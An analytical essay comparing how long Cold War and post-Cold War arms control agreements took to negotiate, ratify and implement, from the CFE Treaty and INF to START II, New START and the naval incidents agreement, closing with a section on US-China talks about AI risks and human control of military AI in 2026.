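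The mandate settled most of the issues that had divided the two sides in Vienna. The new treaty would cover the whole area from the Atlantic to the Urals, bring both alliances down to equal levels, and make inspections a matter of right. Sokov cites the episode as a model for escaping deadlock and advises considering a new mandate that drops the old disagreements. But this mandate was more than a procedural change. The delegates needed 23 months to write it because it contained the main concessions, and Moscow would not have made them in 1980 just to get a fresh start.

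In December 1988, five weeks before the delegates finished, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions, with 50,000 men, from central Europe. He had already accepted unequal cuts in principle, so the announcement mainly made that promise believable. The withdrawal also required no agreement about the number of troops. Brezhnev had announced the withdrawal of 20,000 men and 1,000 tanks from East Germany in 1979, but some in NATO suspected a trick.

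The CFE talks opened in early March 1989 (the State Department gives the 1st, the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* the 9th). By September, the terms already agreed would have required the Pact to dismantle more than 30,000 tanks, while the West made relatively minor cuts, according to the Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks*. The central bargain therefore came before the Berlin Wall fell in November, though communist rule was already weakening in parts of Eastern Europe.

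Those events both helped and complicated the last year of talks. The Soviet Union was already withdrawing its troops from Eastern Europe, so it had less to lose by accepting limits there. But the treaty was designed around two groups of states, and one of them was falling apart. In June 1990 the Hungarian parliament voted 232 to 0 to start negotiating its withdrawal from the Warsaw Pact. The Eastern governments kept acting as a group because they wanted the treaty. German unification in October reduced the number of parties to 22 and raised the prospect of the largest national army in central Europe. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to limit it to 370,000 men, which gave Moscow the cap on German forces it had sought since 1973.

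Negotiators also avoided the old argument about numbers by limiting equipment and leaving soldiers to a later agreement. Inspectors can count tanks more easily than they can decide whether a cook is a soldier. The data problem returned when the treaty was signed on 19 November 1990. American officials told President Bush that Soviet figures differed from earlier ones by between 20,000 and 40,000 items, including at least 6,000 tanks, according to FAS. The discrepancy put ratification at risk but did not stop the signing. The treaty's inspections gave the other parties a way to check the figures, which negotiators in the earlier Vienna talks never had.

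Of the 183 months between Helsinki and the CFE signing, 34 passed before the Pact accepted equal ceilings. For the next 94, until April 1986, the sides disputed data and inspection, and neither leadership pushed for a settlement. NATO then took ten months to prepare for new talks, the mandate took 23 months to negotiate, the talks opened about two months later, and the treaty took another 20. The last stage is famous for its speed largely because the count starts when the talks opened. Including the mandate, the negotiation took 45 months, still less than half as long as START I.

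### Did confidence-building shorten the talks?

In FAS's *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, an American who took part in the CFE negotiation calls the shared experience of Stockholm "every bit as important" to the CFE Treaty as the INF Treaty was. All 23 governments had taken part in Stockholm, and Grinevsky, who had led the Soviet delegation there, was negotiating again in 1990. The CFE mandate also adopted the boundary at the Urals that the Madrid conference had fixed in 1983. That probably avoided a long argument, since the status of Hungary alone had taken three months in 1973.

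Other evidence suggests that the Stockholm measures merely preceded the cuts in conventional forces. Moscow accepted inspection in Stockholm a few months after Gorbachev proposed wider cuts, so one change of policy probably produced both. Lundin, who has good reason to credit the conference, warns against confident claims about causes and says that an agreement on inspections can be "an outcome rather than an initial step". The voluntary measures of 1975 had no visible effect on the talks in Vienna. Dean wrote that in the 1970s NATO governments never systematically analysed how the two sets of negotiations were connected.

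Stockholm also left much of the inspection problem unsolved. Its inspectors looked for large exercises in open country, while CFE inspectors had to count equipment at thousands of declared places. A month before the signing, the delegations had still not decided whether to base the number of inspections on sites or on the military units within them ("objects of verification"). If earlier practice had supplied the answers, that question should have come up and been settled much sooner.

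The INF Treaty gives a rough estimate of how much time experience could save, because negotiators with almost no practice in inspection finished a more intrusive system in under five months. Habits learned in Stockholm therefore plausibly saved the CFE delegations a few months, but probably not much more, although 23 governments take longer to agree than two. The eleven years between Helsinki and Stockholm ended because Soviet policy changed, and there is no good evidence that confidence-building changed it.

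Two kinds of record could decide the question. The first is the drafting history of the CFE inspection rules. Practice saved time if delegates quickly settled the subjects that Stockholm had covered, such as escorts, deadlines and flights over the inspected area, often by copying its wording, and argued for months over new ones, but not if both took equally long. The second is the Soviet general staff's papers from 1987 to 1989. They would show that the experience changed minds if officers used reports from the first inspections to argue for wider access or to stop resisting it. Comparing the 23 governments cannot help, since all of them had been in Stockholm. Nelson's data on some forty negotiations do not settle it either, because their main finding on confidence-building is that agreements containing such measures last longer, which is not evidence of how quickly governments reach them.

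## What happened between signature and effect?

The parties to the CFE Treaty signed it in November 1990, began to apply it in July 1992 and had until November 1995 to get rid of the surplus weapons. START I took much longer. Its last cuts came 124 months after Bush and Gorbachev signed it, which was longer than the negotiations had taken. For each treaty that required reductions, the table gives the time from signature to entry into force and from entry into force to the last required cut.

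| Treaty | Signed | In force | Months | Cuts complete | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | June 1979 | never | – | – | – |
| INF | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 | May 1991 | 36 |
| CFE | November 1990 | July 1992 (provisionally) | 20 | November 1995 (deadline) | 40 |
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | 40 | December 2001 | 84 |
| START II | January 1993 | never | – | – | – |
| Moscow Treaty (strategic warheads) | May 2002 | June 2003 | 12 | December 2012 (deadline), but New START replaced it in 2011 | – |
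| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | 10 | February 2018 | 84 |

Treaties that only forbid something have just the first interval. The longest of those was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's sixteen years.

### The power of 34 senators

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote. According to Aftergood's *Modifying Arms Control Agreements, and More from CRS* (2015), the Congressional Research Service counted around 20 agreements in the previous 60 years that affected American weapons or military activities. The Senate voted down only one, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, in 1999. It never voted on three others that it would probably have rejected.

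A treaty's opponents lose nothing by waiting. Unlike an ordinary bill, a treaty does not die when a Congress ends. According to Palmer (2007), a legislative analyst, it stays with the Foreign Relations Committee. If the committee has already sent it to the full Senate, it goes back and the committee must report it again.

Senators can demand concessions in return for their votes, and *Arms Control Ratification* (Woolf 2015) describes the forms these can take. An amendment changes the treaty's text, so the president must take it back to the other parties. A reservation changes US obligations, and in a two-party treaty the other side must agree to it. Understandings, declarations and conditions on American policy do not need the other parties' approval. Since the Second World War the Senate has not amended any arms control treaty, and it has attached reservations to only two. It has attached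 many conditions, and the number has grown from 12 conditions and declarations for START I to 13 for START II and 29 for New START, counting its understandings. Many of them require reports to Congress or support spending on the weapons that the treaty leaves in place.

The bargain is therefore mainly between senators and the president, but it can also bind later negotiators. The 1972 Interim Agreement allowed the United States 1,054 land-based missile launchers and the Soviet Union 1,618. Congress approved it but added the Jackson amendment, which required equal limits in every future agreement. American negotiators on SALT II had to get the Soviet Union to accept equal limits just after it had signed an agreement that allowed it more launchers.

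### Back to Geneva

Woolf's count misses changes that senators obtain without a formal amendment. Reagan needed 67 votes for the INF Treaty if every senator voted, and he was not assured of them at first. Rowny, his arms control adviser, recalls in memoirs published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that 20 to 25 senators had doubts and that the White House told him to get the number of opponents down to ten.

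The more serious delay came from senators who intended to vote yes. According to The Foreign Service Journal, Democrats wanted the treaty but did not want Vice President Bush to take credit for it in an election year. They argued that it had flaws only they could repair, and they sent the administration hundreds of questions. Senator Sam Nunn objected that a double negative would let Moscow keep making a key part of the SS-20. The Senate also demanded the entire negotiating record, because the Reagan administration had reinterpreted the ABM Treaty using records senators had never seen, and they did not want that to happen again.

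The Journal's author, who had worked on the treaty, clearly found all this tiresome, but some of the doubts were justified. In the spring of 1988, American and Soviet officials met to settle practical matters such as visas and flight call signs, and found that they interpreted the inspection rules differently. Days before the debate was due, Senate leaders put the treaty on hold and asked for clarification in four areas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Gets Report on Disputed Language in INF Pact*. One area included nine questions about inspection.

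Shultz and Shevardnadze settled these points in Geneva on 11 and 12 May. According to the US government history hosted by FAS, the settlement included letting each side send a team to the other's elimination sites to measure every type of missile. The measurements became the standard for all later inspections. The ministers also specified the smallest missile stage that inspectors could look for. Glitman and Obukhov had argued over this the night before they flew to the signing, so the rush to meet the December summit date had probably left work to finish in May.

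Another summit ended the delay. Reagan was due in Moscow at the end of May, though most senators insisted that his trip would not influence them. On 23 May the Senate voted 81 to 13 to set aside an amendment by Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, that would have postponed ratification until the president certified that Soviet reports on the SS-20 were accurate (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572* (1988)). Four days later it approved the treaty by 93 to 5, with a condition on how presidents may interpret it. Reagan said in a statement that day that he doubted the condition was constitutional (Reagan Library (1988)), but he accepted the vote and exchanged the ratification documents with Gorbachev on 1 June.

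Part of the six months went to preparing for inspections, because the United States had nobody to carry them out when Reagan signed the treaty. The Pentagon set up an inspection agency in January 1988 and had picked about 200 inspectors by mid-March, working towards a Senate vote that it expected around 1 April. Politics therefore added about two months, but the delay also gave the inspectors clearer rules.

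### Seven years without ratification

Carter sent SALT II to the Senate on 22 June 1979, four days after signing it. Some critics said its ceilings were no lower than the forces the two countries already had. Others said it would leave Moscow with enough large missiles to destroy every American land-based missile in a first strike. Supporters answered that the United States had more warheads on submarines, which a first strike could not reach. The seizure of American hostages in Iran that November made it even harder to win enough Senate votes.

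After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate majority leader on 3 January 1980 to delay the debate on SALT II, according to FAS. Histories usually say that he withdrew the treaty, but it stayed before the Senate. Under international law, a government that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose unless it makes clear that it will not ratify. Carter announced that year that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev said much the same.

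Reagan, who later called the treaty flawed, continued the arrangement. In May 1982 he promised to do nothing to undercut it if Moscow showed equal restraint. He accused the Soviet government of violations in 1984 and 1985 but did not give up the limits until 26 May 1986. By then the two countries had observed the treaty for almost seven years, including some months after it would have expired.

The informal arrangement did not achieve everything the treaty would have. SALT II would have lowered the ceiling on launchers and bombers from 2,400 to 2,250 at the end of 1981. American forces were already small enough that Reagan could easily keep his promise. The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle weapons, and it still had 2,500 launchers and bombers in 1990, according to *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1996). That was four years after the arrangement ended,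 but the figure suggests that the pledges held numbers roughly steady without producing the cut the treaty would have required.

An unratified treaty was also easier to leave, because Reagan could end American observance with a statement. But his complaint was that the Soviet Union had broken its commitments, and a president could have made the same complaint about a treaty in force.

### START II in two parliaments

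START II would have cut each side to 3,500 strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying more than one warhead. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed it in January 1993. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control after START II* explains that both governments then put off ratification while they worked to bring START I into force. The Senate consented in January 1996, and the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, did so on 14 April 2000, more than seven years after the signing.

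The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) gives the best account of the Russian side. Much of the delay had little to do with the treaty. In 1998 Yeltsin forced the Duma to accept his choice of prime minister, and many members retaliated by ignoring his other priorities. When two ministers came to explain the treaty that June, fewer than 50 members turned up. The Duma put off a debate in December 1998 after American and British air strikes on Iraq, and cancelled one planned for April 1999 when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

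The members also objected to the terms. Either side could meet the limits by taking warheads off its missiles, but could remove no more than four from each. An American Minuteman III had three, so it could lose two and stay in service with one. Most Russian missiles had ten and would still have had six, so Russia would have had to destroy them. A former chairman of the Duma's defence committee estimated that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles, which it could not afford, to reach the level the treaty allowed. Yeltsin's ministers replied that the old missiles were wearing out anyway, and that without the treaty the United States would stay far ahead.

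Politics explains more of the wait than these objections do. Elections in late 1999 weakened the Communists, who had led the opposition, and Yeltsin resigned on 31 December. Vladimir Putin got the treaty approved three and a half months later, with its limits unchanged. The delay had forced the only important revision, in 1997. START I and the INF Treaty counted the time allowed for cuts from entry into force, but START II required both sides to finish by 1 January 2003, whenever it took effect. Each year of waiting left less time, so the two presidents agreed to extend the deadline to the end of 2007. The Senate then had to approve the extension.

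The Duma made Russian ratification depend on American approval of several 1997 agreements that modified the ABM Treaty. Many senators disliked those agreements, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. START II never took effect. The 1992 negotiations had gone faster partly because Russia was in no position to resist, but the terms it accepted gave the Duma its best arguments for delaying START II.

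### One signature, four successors

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, less than five months after signing START I, and left strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. These four states and the United States had to settle which successor states the treaty bound. On 23 May 1992 they signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made all five countries parties to START I. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In letters to Bush, their leaders pledged to eliminate every strategic weapon on their territory within the treaty's seven-year reduction period.

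The Senate approved START I on 1 October 1992, and the Russian parliament did so on 4 November. Russia then refused to exchange the documents that would bring the treaty into force until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed on dismantling their nuclear forces and joined the NPT. Moscow and Washington both wanted Russia to be the only nuclear power among the Soviet successor states, and START I gave Moscow a way to press for this.

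Belarus ratified both treaties in February 1993, and Kazakhstan joined the NPT a year later. Ukraine held out because its politicians wanted compensation for the warheads and some assurance against Russia before giving them up. In November 1993 its parliament ratified START I with reservations that put the promise to join the NPT in doubt. In January 1994 the Ukrainian, Russian and American presidents agreed in a Trilateral Statement that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel and security assurances. The parliament accepted the statement in February but still refused to join the NPT, according to FAS. It agreed to join that November, and the five states brought START I into force in Budapest on 5 December 1994.

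Of the 40 months, about ten went to settling who the parties were, five and a half to the American and Russian votes, and 25 to the delay caused by Russia's condition. Without the condition, START I could have entered into force by early 1993 if Ukraine had been willing to ratify it without reservations. But the condition helped get three countries to give up nuclear weapons, which mattered more than starting the treaty on time.

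The CFE Treaty faced the same problem. Several new states had replaced one signatory, and the treaty could not enter into force until all the parties had ratified it. In July 1992 they agreed to apply it provisionally while the last of them finished ratifying. By September the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) was already referring to it as a treaty in force, though it did not fully enter into force until 9 November.

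Provisional application put the CFE Treaty into effect less than four months early, although nobody could be sure in July that the wait would be so short. Provisional application works when all the parties accept a treaty and some are slow to ratify it. The START I parties could also have applied their treaty provisionally in 1992, but Russia had little reason to agree because it would have lost its leverage over Ukraine.

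### Destroying the weapons

On the day the INF Treaty entered into force, the United States declared 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors had to check these figures at every declared site between 30 and 90 days later. From 1 July to 29 August 1988, American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31. Soviet crews blew up the first SS-20 on 22 July, before the inspections were finished.

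The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to eliminate the missiles it covered, and the first 18 months to eliminate the shorter-range ones. According to FAS's list of Soviet eliminations by treaty year, the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 957 shorter-range missiles on 27 October 1989, about a month early. It finished the SS-20s last. It had destroyed 192 of the 654 missiles after one year and 454 after two, and after the last missiles it destroyed the last launchers on 28 May 1991, four days before the deadline. Together the two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles.

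START I allowed seven years from entry into force, in three phases, because both sides had to dismantle silos, submarines and bombers as well as missiles. The United States needed less time than that. By late 1996, five years before the deadline, it had 1,607 launchers and bombers, only seven more than the final limit. The former Soviet states had 1,760 and had made 82 per cent of their cut, but they used much more of the remaining time. Ukraine started destroying its heavy bombers in November 1998, and Russia began on the mobile launchers of one missile type a week before the deadline. The United States was paying for much of this dismantling. The Congressional Research Service puts American spending on securing and eliminating Soviet-era nuclear, chemical and biological weapons at over $1 billion a year.

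On 5 December 2001 the United States and Russia announced that they had met START I's final limits, more than nineteen years after the talks opened. By then the United States had carried out 335 inspections and Russia 243, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* (2022).

### Which waits left someone exposed?

The 40 months between START I's signature and its entry into force made little difference to the size of the two arsenals, because much of the reduction happened during that time. American crews began removing Minuteman II missiles from their silos in July 1992, before the Senate had voted, and in April 1993 President Clinton announced a faster timetable for the American cuts. Both governments had lost their main reason for keeping so many weapons, and Russia could not afford to maintain its own.

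The wait for START I to take effect delayed the checking. The treaty's first inspections began on 1 March 1995, and until then Washington relied on satellites, a few trial measures and the INF Treaty's monitors at Votkinsk. The Senate committee reported in 1992 that the CIA could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for missiles in storage. This did not alarm the committee, because it thought the successor states were too disorganised to cheat on a large scale, though it said that a united, hostile Soviet Union would have caused "much more concern". The wait would have been dangerous if that judgement had been wrong.

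The weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were a more immediate risk, since nobody could be sure in 1993 that Ukraine would give up its share. An earlier entry into force would not have removed that risk, because START I limited total numbers of weapons, and the three countries' promise to join the NPT was in the Lisbon Protocol.

The INF Treaty gave both sides up to three years to eliminate the missiles it banned. But it prohibited production from the start and placed inspectors at the factory gate, so a Soviet government that changed its mind in 1989 would have kept several hundred SS-20s and had trouble secretly building more.

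Only START II's failure clearly deprived the parties of something they did not get another way. The loss of its warhead ceiling mattered little, because the Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a lower one, between 1,700 and 2,200, and entered into force within about a year (Woolf (2008), in *Nuclear Arms Control*). But the Moscow Treaty did not replace START II's ban on land-based missiles with several warheads, which most tempt an enemy to strike first because one incoming warhead can destroy ten. START II would have eliminated the SS-18 by 2003, or by 2007 under the extension, and Russia still had some in service in the 2020s.

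## Why were some agreements quick?

START II's negotiators turned a short outline into a signed treaty in 200 days, but the treaty then went more than nine years without taking effect. Washington and Moscow finished three other agreements in about a year or less. In the table, the time for the agreement on incidents at sea starts with the first round of talks. For START II and the other two, it starts with the presidents' first public commitment.

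| Agreement | Months to signature | Inherited text | Inherited staff | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea, May 1972 | 7 | The law of the high seas and the rules for avoiding collisions | Serving naval officers | Minimum distances between ships; merchant ships until 1973 |
| START II, January 1993 | 6½ | START I | START I negotiators | Limits on warheads that a side removed and stored |
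| Moscow Treaty, May 2002 | 6 | Two presidents' statements | Few specialists needed | Verification; a shared way of counting |
| New START, April 2010 | 12 | START I's definitions and inspection rules | Former START I inspectors | Factory monitors; most telemetry |

### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s Soviet warships harassed American aircraft carriers by aiming weapons at them, dazzling them with searchlights and steering dangerously close. American jets flew low over Soviet ships. In May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with two Soviet destroyers in two days, and some in Congress wanted the navy to consider opening fire in such cases, according to David Winkler's paper in *Conflict and Cooperation* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1996). The Johnson administration instead proposed talks on 16 April 1968, and Moscow took almost 31 months to accept.

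Another eleven months passed before the delegations met. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), dated 19 February, gave the agencies until 8 March to study the issues and draw up a negotiating plan. Talks opened in Moscow that October and ended in Washington the following May, days before Nixon left for his summit with Brezhnev. The two navies needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith's *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this to naval staffs discussing practical matters away from political attention.

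The officers also started from rules that both fleets already recognised. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, they agreed to follow the 1958 convention on the high seas, then added bans on simulated attacks and on shining searchlights at each other's bridges. They also adopted standard signals and promised not to obstruct flight operations.

The Soviet delegation wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused because such limits would have hindered their intelligence-gathering and might have set a precedent for talks on the law of the sea. After the first round, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, of Kissinger's staff, drafted a note telling Nixon that the talks had met all the major American objectives, partly because the Soviet side had put off questions about encounters between aircraft, which the American delegation had no authority to discuss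 (Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*). In May the Soviet side also dropped its demand for fixed distances, on the understanding that it could raise the issue again. It did so at later meetings, but Washington never agreed.

The Soviet navy had its own reasons to settle. A Soviet captain told an American delegate that the navy had put men in their early thirties in command of new missile ships and worried about their judgement. Winkler thinks prestige mattered too, since no other Soviet service had a direct relationship with its American counterpart. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* argues that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited its own strategy, and that the agreement did not ease tension. The quarrel over distances supports the point about strategy. But the agreement was meant to reduce incidents, and Winkler's *Trust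 Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that they fell substantially in the first ten years.

### Two treaties built on START I

On 17 June 1992 Bush and Yeltsin agreed that each country would cut its strategic warheads to between 3,800 and 4,250 within seven years of START I's entry into force, with deeper cuts to follow (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Joint Understanding on Reductions in Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1992). The two governments would write these cuts into a treaty that built on START I's provisions (Federation of American Scientists, *The Joint Understanding on the Elimination of MIRVed ICBMs*, 1992). START II could be short because START I already defined the weapons and set out how to inspect them.

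Russia supplied a draft of START II in November. The American secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, replied in Stockholm on 13 and 14 December, and the two teams then met in Geneva for two four-day stretches (chronology on the Federation of American Scientists site). Bush had lost the election, and The Independent called the Geneva meeting a last-ditch attempt to finish before he left office. He signed the treaty on 3 January and sent it to the Senate on 15 January, five days before his term ended (Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*).

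Linton Brooks, who led the American group in Geneva, told the PIR Center that there were no formal delegations and the two sides worked almost as one. He also said they could not have agreed on the treaty six months earlier or later. An American official had found that the military was applying the president's guidance on nuclear forces to excess, which left room for deeper cuts, and Russia had run out of money. Russian officials worried that the United States could store the warheads it removed and later put them back, but they stopped asking for a limit once it was clear that Washington would not accept one.

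As START I neared its expiry date of 5 December 2009, the United States and Russia disagreed about what kind of agreement should replace it. Russia wanted a treaty with the same detailed definitions and counting rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, George W. Bush's administration preferred to adapt the Moscow Treaty and add an annex on monitoring. In April 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed to negotiate a full treaty, New START, with verification based on the two countries' experience of START I. Both negotiating teams included former START I inspectors. They finished in March 2010, and the presidents signed the treaty on 8 April.

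The December 1987 summit date sped up the INF negotiations because the main terms were already settled. The New START negotiators still had too much to do in 2009, and they missed START I's December expiry by four months. New START did not take effect until 5 February 2011, so for fourteen months neither side had a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic forces.

New START took twelve months to negotiate, while START I took another 22 months after Moscow stopped linking it to missile defence. The START I teams had already done much of their drafting before those 22 months began, so starting from START I probably saved New START's negotiators at least ten months. The saving could have been smaller if the leaders of 1990 had given START I a higher priority. The inherited procedures also worked at once, and the two countries exchanged over 1,700 notifications and carried out 33 inspections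 in New START's first eleven months.

### The Moscow Treaty

On 13 November 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, whatever Russia did. Vladimir Putin promised cuts too but wanted them in a treaty. The two presidents signed one on 24 May 2002. It has five articles, and in the main one each government committed to the reductions its president had already announced.

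*Negotiating Stability* (Cortino, 2025), which draws on interviews with people connected to the talks, describes the treaty as something of a consolation prize for Russia after the United States left the ABM Treaty. That description fits the treaty better than the cuts, because Bush announced the cuts a month before he gave notice of withdrawal.

The Moscow Treaty was quick to negotiate because it left out most of what had occupied the START I delegations. The two sides did not agree on which warheads counted, and each could decide the make-up of its own forces. They had meant to include verification, but the talks on it stalled. They agreed to continue the talks after the signing, but made no progress. START I remained in force, so its inspectors could still see much of what was happening. But it was due to expire three years before the 2012 deadline for the cuts, so without New START no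 inspector would have been present when the limit took effect. The limit would also have bound the two countries for only one day, because the Moscow Treaty was due to expire on the day of the deadline.

### Prepared earlier or left for later

Bennett's *Evolution of Treaties* (2025), written for the Secure World Foundation, examines ten treaties and draws on interviews with 21 diplomats, officials and researchers. Bennett found that in most cases governments had prepared for years or decades before a political opening allowed them to negotiate. Several countries had worked for thirty years on how to verify a chemical weapons ban before the treaty of the early 1990s. Negotiators also copy wording from earlier treaties, especially for procedures such as joining or leaving.

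The sample limits what these findings can prove. Bennett chose the treaties partly for their success, the interviewees were mostly Western, and most of the treaties had many parties, unlike the four agreements here. Long preparation may be just as common among efforts that fail. For example, governments have spent decades discussing a ban on producing fissile material for weapons without beginning formal negotiations.

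Bennett also found that shorter negotiations succeed more often, mainly because a long one gives governments, staff and security conditions more time to change. The causation probably runs the other way too, since governments that already agree finish quickly. The START treaties are exceptions, as START I took nine years to negotiate and then worked for fifteen, while START II took 200 days and never entered into force.

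Bennett's account of long preparation fits START II and New START well. New START took a year to negotiate, but its negotiators drew on nine years of earlier bargaining and fifteen of inspection, so it doesn't show that two rivals could write a treaty with inspections that quickly without such groundwork. Those earlier years shouldn't all be counted toward New START, because they also produced a working treaty of their own. The Moscow Treaty needed little preparation because its negotiators left the difficult work undone. The agreement on incidents at sea falls between these cases, since the navies borrowed rules from existing law and set the hardest question aside.

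Governments often find it hard to return to what they set aside. The two navies extended their agreement to merchant ships at the first annual review in 1973, which nobody had objected to, but they never agreed on fixed distances. Governments did not agree on how to verify warhead cuts below START I's level until New START, eight years after the Moscow Treaty. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, and governments did not agree to ban those until 1996, in a treaty that has not entered into force.

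### Ways around a two-thirds vote

New START won the Senate's consent by 71 votes to 26, only six more than the two-thirds it needed. Agreements in other legal forms do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The 1972 naval agreement was an executive agreement, like the hotline memorandum, and took effect the day it was signed, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972). A later president can end such an agreement without asking Congress, and it lacks the political backing that a Senate vote gives a treaty. But George W. Bush also left the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress, after less than thirty years. American and Russian officers were still reviewing the naval agreement in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Eleven other NATO countries signed agreements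 with Moscow on the same subject, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

The annual reviews probably did more to preserve the naval agreement than its legal form. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer warned that the Soviets could then claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and argued that the United States should raise its complaint at the review. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

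Executive agreements have a narrower use in arms control proper. Under the 1961 law that created the arms control agency, a president needed a treaty or authority from Congress to commit the United States to limiting its armaments. Nixon therefore sent the 1972 Interim Agreement on missile launchers to both houses, where it needed only a simple majority in each. This saved no time, since the Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty took effect on the same day in October. Involving the House also made it easier for members of Congress to attach terms, such as the Jackson amendment. An agreement backed by a law is politically harder to abandon than a purely executive one, but a later Congress can change that law by simple majority. The Interim Agreement was due to last only five years in any case.

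Political commitments, such as the Stockholm Document, do not need legislative approval. The United States and China both accept the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of rules for warships and aircraft that is not legally binding. A government can drop such a commitment with a statement, as Bush could have done with the cuts he announced in 2001 before they became part of a treaty. Governments may still keep a political commitment for years if breaking it would harm their interests, but they have no legal obligation to do so.

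### What saved time, and when

- **Leaving out the disputed part** worked in 1963, 1972 and 2002. The rest has to be worth having on its own, and both sides must be able to live without the missing part, possibly for good.
- **Reusing text and staff** helped with START II and New START. It requires an earlier agreement on the same subject, and people who have recently put it into practice.
- **A short outline from the leaders** settled the main terms of START II before anyone drafted the treaty. Both leaders must already want roughly the same result.
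- **Letting practitioners negotiate** suited the two navies, whose officers all stood to gain from fewer collisions. It would help less where one service would lose weapons.
- **A fixed date** hurried the INF and START II negotiators once they had settled the main terms. START I's expiry date did not do the same for New START.
- **A fresh mandate** freed the talks on conventional forces in Europe from their old disputes, after Moscow had decided to accept unequal cuts.
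- **A lighter legal form** avoids the two-thirds vote. It suits rules of conduct best, since a binding limit on American weapons still needs Congress.

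## Do the political delays recur in the US-China talks on AI?

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round of AI talks until September 2026, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade negotiations, according to National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Xi visited Washington the same week. The two governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News'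 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

People on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, that the two sides had left the specifics to November because time had been short. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* expected them to discuss a shared scale of AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added assessing advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due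 that month. It was unclear in early December whether the two sides had met.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later in the same interview to "major military actions". The second wording might cover only the launch of an operation, while the first might also cover a drone's choice of target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It is broader than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. However, both presidents affirmed the Lima statement, while the details of the new understanding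 come from Bessent.

### Who speaks for each government on AI?

In the missile talks, everyone knew which department owned the weapons, and the agencies argued over what to concede. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, finds that neither government has settled who is responsible for frontier AI. The power to restrict models belongs to agencies that cannot evaluate them, rather than to those that understand them. The table simplifies the paper's account.

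| Task | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Cyber security and intelligence | National Security Agency; National Cyber Director | Ministries of state security and public security |
| Industry | Commerce Department | Industry ministry; state planning commission |
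| Talks with the other side | Treasury, in the lead; State Department | He Lifeng's trade team; foreign ministry |
| Power over a model's release | No settled owner; review is voluntary | Cyberspace Administration, through registration |

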